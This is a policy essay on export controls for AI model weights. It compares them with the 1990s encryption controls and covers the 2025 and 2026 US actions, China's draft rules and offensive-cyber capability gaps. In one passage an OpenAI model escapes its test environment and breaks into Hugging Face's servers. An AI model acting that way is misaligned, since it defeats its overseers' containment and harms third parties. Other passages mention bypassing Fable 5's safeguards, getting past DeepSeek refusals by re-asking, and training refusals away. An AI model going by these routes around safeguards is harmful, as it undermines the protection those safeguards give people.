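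The bureau used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, such as additions and multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. The bureau did not set the limit lower because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been ineffective.

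Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence or an exemption, whatever the destination. Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 listed places, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or one of those places did not need a licence if they took certain security measures. They could then also keep the weights in most other countries, but not in China. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained on chips made with American technology.

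| Weights and recipient | What the January 2025 rule would have required |
|---|---|
| Closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, to anyone | No licence |
| Closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to a French company with the required security | No licence |
| The same model, to a Polish or Brazilian company | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| The same model, to a Chinese company | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |
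| Any published model, to anyone | No licence |

The bureau said it was strict because a single leak might let a terrorist group use the model permanently, and it would then be difficult to stop more copies from spreading. It concluded that it should guard the first copy very carefully.

The bureau exempted published weights because it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open models. Small research groups used them to study safety, for example, and small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. The bureau concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep watching for new risks. *Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-model development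 outside the controls. The bureau intended this, but its reasons depended on how far open models lagged behind closed ones in January 2025, so a later government could accept those reasons and still reach a different judgement.

The rule also exempted a closed model from licensing if training it took less computing than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If a Chinese company had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, American companies could have exported the weights of any closed model trained with less than that. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. The exemption was more generous than the encryption rules of 1996, which let officials disregard what foreigners could already get elsewhere, but it also meant that foreign publishers could narrow an American control by releasing better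 models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It did not specifically object to the control on weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told officials not to enforce the rule, and the bureau promised to repeal it formally and replace it later. The licence requirement for weights therefore provides no evidence about whether such a requirement works.

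### Switching off the published exclusion

A future government could not control open weights just by deleting the exemption from entry 4E091, because the general exclusion for published material would still cover them. As currently worded in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 734.7 Published* applies to software or technology that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from a public website. Weights that a company shares only with approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, would not qualify.

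The exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets certain conditions, a remnant of the 1990s rules. Files for making guns also remain controlled when posted online if they are ready for use in a 3D printer or machine tool. As of August 2026 there was no exception for model weights, so the government would have to write one to control published weights.

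A short exception of this kind could keep the weights of any model above a stated level of ability under export controls even after publication, unless the developer had first given the government its test results. Controlling published weights would copy what the government did to encryption in 1996. The test-results condition would resemble the rules of 2000, which let programmers publish source code if they notified the government.

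Without a new exception, officials would have difficulty stopping a release by writing to the developer. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export now requires a licence. But the letter can cover only items subject to the export rules, and published weights are not. Officials might argue that weights are still controlled until someone uploads them, so a letter sent earlier could forbid the upload. The developer would reply that the regulations list posting online as a way to publish, and that they protect even a manuscript or dataset sent to reviewers before publication. A written exception would settle the point but would invite the free-speech challenge that the encryption rules faced.

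An export rule is also an awkward way to control a public download, because it would apply to foreigners but not to Americans, and a website cannot easily tell them apart. According to a Just Security article on software export bans, developers would have to verify each user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and the rule would do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection is more serious if the government is worried about a cyberattack or a biological weapon, since the attacker may well be American.

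### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on the release of powerful models. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access its new models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In the letter he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times.

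The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

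The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but did not apply to Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and both models returned on 1 July. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

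On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

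### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The new claim was that a person who types a question into a model on an American server and gets an answer has received an export.

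The bureau's own record counts against that claim. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. The January 2025 rule expressly left remote access to even the most advanced models unrestricted. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

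Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), but only if it amounts to a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

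The best argument for the department is distillation, in which a company asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. Distillation can therefore transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring any files. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, which engineers can sometimes turn back into source code. The existing rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in America as a deemed export. The distillation argument also fits the order badly, because a few companies asking millions of questions could justify limits on bulk use but would hardly justify banning a single Canadian employee from asking ten.

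The Harvard essay describes a different theory, suggested by Alan Rozenshtein, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it told a foreign user how to build a controlled item. That theory would avoid the question of whether the model had been released, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

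The letter also relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, which applies to a short list of countries including China and Russia, so it probably could not support a ban on users in Britain or Japan. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court no longer had an immediate reason to rule.

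On this evidence, the department would probably have lost under the existing regulations, though Congress could change them. Export law applies more naturally to weights than to hosted models, because someone who receives the weights receives the technology itself. But it stops applying to weights as soon as the developer makes them public, because published technology is excluded.

### A control over the only copies

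The June order blocked access more effectively than the encryption rules or the copyright suits ever did, since within hours almost nobody could use either model. But this depended on Anthropic holding the only copies. The company could comply by switching the models off, and users had no files to keep, copy or move to another country.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, the same letter would have had very little effect. The order is therefore evidence of how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model, but not of how well it could suppress published weights.

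The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the models away from Americans, much as the export rules of the 1990s had left Americans using weaker browsers. It also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models whose weights they could keep. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to play down fears of an American "kill switch" for AI. The instruction suggests that the fear was common enough to worry American officials, but it doesn't show how many customers changed models.

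### What the government has done about open weights

The voluntary review of powerful models before release reportedly exempts open-weight ones, and MacCarthy wants to end that exemption. The exemption is difficult to examine. The Information's November 2026 article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose how the review works.

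The discussion of bans began after Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models, and some officials reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten observed that the parts of the administration hostile to open weights had not explicitly asked for a full ban.

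Forbidding Americans to use a foreign model would not be an export control, so the exclusion for published material would not prevent it. The government might use a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard essay calls that order a poor fit for Anthropic because it was designed for imports, but that design would make it a better fit for Chinese models. The order rests partly on an emergency-powers statute that forbids controls on "informational materials". A court might therefore have to decide whether weights are information or a product, which is close to the question in the First Amendment cases.

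Companies took sides in July 2026, although not always consistently. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped the two companies against advocates of open weights. By 27 July, OpenAI had signed the industry letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed.

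In a statement that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban on American businesses would be poorly targeted, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He added that a ban would not affect a model that China trained in secret for its army. Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

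The third proposal could restrict open weights more than the denial suggests. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the test. If the developer could not release it, the test would work as a licence. A company with a closed model might pass by adding safeguards on its own servers, but users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The same test could therefore be harder for open models to pass. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks because those weapons would endanger China too.

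David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones became scarcer, so its proposals deserve close examination, but this doesn't show that open models are safe.

Amodei went further on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would require outside tests of the leading developers' models and let the government block risky training. In December Axios reported, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called this plan regulatory capture too. Blocking training before any weights exist would avoid the problem of copies, but the legislation would not stop a Chinese developer from training and publishing a model.

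### Two readings of the encryption precedent

Critics of the June order see the encryption export controls of the 1990s as a warning. EFF objected that the government had singled out one company while leaving models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary scheme, and that competitors were already catching up. If competitors were catching up, the order could have achieved only a short delay, during which it kept the best tools from people who repair software.

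Coin Center calls the dispute "the first Crypto War all over again". It compares the dispute to the one over the Clipper Chip, a device the government promoted in the 1990s that would have encrypted messages but let officials read them. Criminals and hostile states would not have chosen it, so only law-abiding users would have had the weaker protection. Coin Center sees the same mistake in AI models that refuse to help with anything resembling hacking.

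It supports this with an incident at Hugging Face. During a test of its hacking abilities, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

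The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without a hosting company's restrictions. It is weaker evidence against all controls, because a host could give vetted defenders a less restricted version, much as the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 in late June. But a company under attack may not have time to be vetted.

The same history gives some support to Khawam, who argued in September 2026 for controls at the right chokepoints. In the 1990s, the export rules changed what Netscape and Microsoft shipped, which affected ordinary customers. The critics are also right that the rules did not stop determined users.

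They lead to different policies for weights. If the determined user is the danger, requiring an American licence for publication is useful only while people cannot download an equally capable foreign model. A government that expects foreign releases has to control something that people cannot copy, and chips are the clearest candidate. The 2025 rule rested on the same idea, since the bureau believed that nobody could train a model above the rule's limit without thousands of advanced chips. On the day the bureau announced the end of that rule, it also warned companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

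## How weights differ from the earlier files: making, running, replacing and misusing them

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so officials today could quite easily list the organisations able to do it. They could not have made such a list in the 1990s of everyone able to write a rival to PGP, which took one programmer.

### Few companies can lead, but more can catch up

Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and France and Britain one each. A government that wants to act before a model's first release therefore has few companies to deal with, and each depends on large data centres that are hard to hide. Encryption was much less concentrated, and the 1999 survey found products from 35 countries outside the United States.

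More companies can match a model as it gets older, because catching up costs less than getting there first. Epoch AI's newsletter on AI trends, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, nevertheless released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

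Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain part of this. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei wrote that it takes far less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Better training methods and cheaper chips also help developers who don't use distillation.

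Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. A rival would need $100 million after one year, $11 million after three and a little over $1 million after five. Only a handful of companies could pay $300 million, but many universities and some criminal groups could pay $1 million. These numbers are invented, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that, if recent trends continue, any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap.

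A limit on training computation, like the one in the January 2025 rule, therefore protects less each year. As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations and stay under the limit, so officials would have to keep lowering it and regulating more companies.

### Size slows copying without stopping it

A trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits a weight takes up 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. Downloading it takes about 67 minutes at 1 gigabit a second and about 11 hours at 100 megabits a second. Even the slower download takes less than half as long as it took to download a compressed film over a telephone modem in 2000.

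Some models are larger, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The table assumes 4 bits per weight for all three models.

| File | Size | Download at 100 megabits a second | Download at 1 gigabit a second | Hardware needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | 60 kilobytes | Instant | Instant | A home computer of 1999 |
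| Compressed film, 2000 | 650 megabytes | 52 seconds | 5 seconds | A home computer of 2000 |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 3.5 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 28 seconds | A laptop |
| Model with a trillion weights | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 3 hours | 18 such chips |

The size of a model is a bigger problem for someone who wants to offer copies to others. A student with a free web page could give DeCSS to a thousand visitors by sending a total of 60 megabytes. A thousand copies of the trillion-weight model come to 500 terabytes, which would take one machine more than six weeks to send at 1 gigabit a second. Few hobbyists will run a mirror like that, so most people depend on large download sites, which governments can give orders to. BitTorrent avoids this problem, as it did with the leaked LLaMA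 weights. Size should therefore help a government reduce casual copying, but it will not stop people who are willing to look for a torrent.

### Running a model at home or on rented chips

PGP and DeCSS ran on ordinary home computers, but to answer quickly, a large AI model has to fit into the fast memory of accelerators, chips designed for the calculations AI models use. A 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, which leaves 60 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

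Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A single user needs much less hardware and can rent it. Seven accelerators cost about $700 a day at about $100 each, the rate implied by the Interconnects estimate for an eight-trillion-weight model.

Paying a hosting company by the amount of text processed is cheaper still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a simulated company network to break into, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices,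 and other hosts may charge more or less.

The need for hardware therefore does little to keep people from using a large model, but it makes many of them depend on a company. A host that charges by the token can read users' prompts. A company that rents out bare chips knows less about what its customers are doing, though a government could make it check who they are. Officials had no such way to control PGP, because its users needed nothing from anyone once they had the program.

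People can also run large models slowly on cheap machines, as the hobbyists with $1,500 computers did in Alec Muffett's example. That is fast enough for a few questions, but an attack that uses 100 million tokens would take nearly four months at ten tokens a second.

Smaller models remove even this limit. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Stanford REAP's *China’s AI Heist* describes capable open-weight models moving quickly from data centres to laptops and phones during 2026.

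Ahmad Osman predicted at a 2026 engineering conference that a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). He called this conservative, and it is more cautious than Epoch's figure would suggest. At 4 bits a weight, such a card holds at most 64 billion weights, so the prediction depends on someone training a much smaller model with the same abilities. If Osman is right, enthusiasts will be able to run an equally good model at home about a year and a half after GLM-5.2's release. A government that relied on hosting companies to watch for misuse of models this capable would then be unable to monitor many users.

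### Models go out of date

Songs are hard to replace, because someone who wants to hear "Yesterday" will not settle for a different song of equal quality. Encryption programs are easier to replace, because any well-designed one with a long enough key keeps a message secret. AI models are also replaceable, but much better ones soon appear, whereas a good cipher from 1999 can still keep a message secret.

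SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares open and closed models on a combined score from four tests. By this measure, open models took sixteen months to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from its release in March 2023 to July 2024. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 matched it that December, only seven months later.

More recent estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and four months in May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures may be too low, because the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also notes that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the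 models look worse than they are and the gap look larger.

Models go out of date, which gives a government trying to suppress them some help that record companies never had. Someone who copied a hit album in 2001 could enjoy it for decades, but the leaked LLaMA weights lost most of their appeal within five months, when Meta published a better model. Most users of a suppressed model would likewise move to a newer one, even if the government never found all the copies. But if an equally good model is already available, they can switch on the day of the ban, so banning one model may achieve little.

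However, an old model keeps its dangerous abilities. A model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus will still be able to do so after ten better models have appeared. Whether it becomes safer with age depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

### What four to seven months buys

AISI based its estimate of the gap in hacking ability on two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a badly designed cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

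In the second, the models had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". A full break-in takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks to test models on. The network also had nobody defending it, so the result is better evidence of the gap between models than of how they would do against an alert company.

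In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Suppose a software company finds a flaw in January and fixes it in February, and most of its customers install the fix by April. An open model that can exploit the flaw would do far less damage in May than in January. Three more months of delay would almost double a four-month window, but wouldn't help a hospital that never installs updates.

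AISI also warned that its estimate might not apply to the latest advances. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. Open models had not matched them by July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI tested whether models could exploit a flaw to run any command on the target. The leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none.

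Delay can also be measured as a gap in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that models could complete. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If both figures hold, open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. If the best closed models can handle tasks of roughly three hours, the best open ones would manage an hour and a half. A control that held open models back for another 5.7 months would reduce the ratio to a quarter. The ratio is more reliable than the hours, since one model's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use five times as many tokens.

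A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. Amodei expects that capable models may be able to help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing and distributing Covid vaccines. Delaying such a model by six months would still leave a government unprepared unless it had started work on defences years earlier.

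### Chinese releases and Beijing's new rules

An American control can delay access to a model only until someone elsewhere publishes one as good. In September 2026 Hedlin wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. If an American company had a powerful open model ready in January and a Chinese company was going to publish its equal in May, stopping the American release would delay public access to a model that capable by four months. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI.

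American companies publish weights too. Hedlin cites a model that the startup Thinking Machines launched in July 2026 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. The French company Mistral has published weights since 2023. If releases from China stopped, these developers would still supply some open-weight models, though perhaps not ones as strong.

Webster, who edits a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but that it has not decided where to draw the line. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers noticed only the call for open source. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support for open models might not last.

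Webster thinks the Chinese government is unlikely to ban releases out of fear of dissidents, because it already watches the platforms they would need to reach people. The government would worry more about a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Criminals might use such a model against Chinese systems, and the world might blame China for the damage, as many people did over Covid. Officials might also change their minds if someone showed that a model could help design a pathogen. But American companies are about six months ahead, so Chinese officials expect to see trouble there first, which gives them a reason to allow releases for now.

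Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably to attract cloud customers, and then published weights again with Qwen 3.8. Like Moonshot, it now wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host its model.

The Chinese government has since moved closer to regulating releases. In July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public releases (CNAS, 2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected three tiers: free release for basic models, a security review for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

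On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and technology that was already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises further details from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft lists models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the threshold Washington chose in January 2025), models with more than 2 trillion weights, and models with abilities among the world's top ten.

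Kimi K3 is above the size limit, but open-source technology would get an automatic licence, so Moonshot would apparently have to report a release like K3 and could then go ahead. Other parts of the draft are stricter, including a ban on exporting models trained on what China calls "core data". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for discovering software flaws. An open model good at finding flaws might qualify for the automatic licence and also fall under the restriction. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the proposal was open for comment.

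The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. If Beijing did cut it off, an American control on new releases would become much more effective, because the two governments would together cover most of the leading developers, though people would still have the Chinese models they had already downloaded. No single foreign government could have given Washington that much help in the encryption dispute.

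Hedlin suggests competing with Chinese models instead. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met standards for performance and safety. Legal streaming made it easier for people to stop pirating films, and a good American model might similarly draw users away from less safe ones. But it would not attract someone who wanted a model because it lacked safeguards.

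### When one user is enough

For the gravest harms from AI, average use, which the anti-piracy studies measured, matters much less than whether any one person succeeds.

Suppose a dangerous model has 10 million users, ten of whom want to cause a disaster, and each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. Now suppose a ban keeps out nine-tenths of all users but only one of the ten attackers, because the other nine are determined.

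| Situation | Users | Attackers | Chance that each one succeeds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 million | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Ban on the model | 1 million | 9 | 5% | 37% |
| No ban, but attacks are harder to carry out | 10 million | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |

A ban that removed 90 per cent of copying would be a great success for a film studio, but in this example it barely changes the risk. Halving each attacker's chance of success nearly halves the risk. The numbers are invented, and the ban would look more effective if they assumed that most attackers were impulsive and gave up easily.

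Webster responds to fears of a lone attacker by arguing that a model is only part of what an attack needs. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, a team of security experts with enormous computing resources had been using it to look for flaws. An attacker would need comparable skill and resources, and would also have to be someone held back by the limits of existing models and tools. Webster is not sure many such people exist.

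Evidence from mid-2026 supports part of this argument. Hardware does little to limit hacking, since one of AISI's full attempts on a simulated network cost $1.19 with a rented model. Safeguards also do little to limit it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Lack of skill still limited attackers, at least against well-protected targets. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but only after someone had told it to and given it initial access. Gaining that access already takes some skill. But the models supply more of the skill with each release, and AISI's hardest tasks are hard because they normally require an expert. Webster's reply therefore becomes weaker as open models improve, even if attackers learn nothing.

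In biology, an attacker must also obtain materials and do laboratory work, which a downloaded model cannot do for him. Amodei fears that the materials are too common to stop anyone. Developers can still make the attack harder, and Webster mentions training models to refuse and leaving key information out of the training data. With open weights, leaving information out is probably safer, because users can often train a refusal away. They might also add the missing information by further training, but they would have to find it first.

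This gives developers an option that didn't exist for encryption software. The 40-bit browsers were meant to be a harmless version of a sensitive product, but they failed because the short key weakened the protection for everyone. By contrast, a model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses can still write software and translate letters as well as a model with it. The same approach is much harder for hacking, because a model that can repair programs can usually find their flaws too.

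### Defenders need the files as well

Supporters of strong encryption argued that it protected far more people than it endangered. They had a good case, because a cipher can hide a criminal's messages but cannot break into anyone's computer. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, so its benefit to defenders depends on whether they act faster than attackers.

The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that open weights give organisations more control over technology they rely on. AISI stresses the risks of open weights but also says that some safety research needs access to weights, including part of its own work on what happens inside models.

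Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in is the clearest practical example. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the attacker was a closed OpenAI model, so keeping its weights secret had not prevented it from doing harm. That is a fair objection to the view that closed models are safe, though OpenAI could at least shut its model down.

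Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For hacking, whether defenders gain more may differ between organisations. A large software company can scan its own code with an open model before attackers do, and may have had a better closed model months earlier. A small clinic with nobody to install updates will gain little from either model, and is the kind of weakly defended target that Kimi K3 could already attack.
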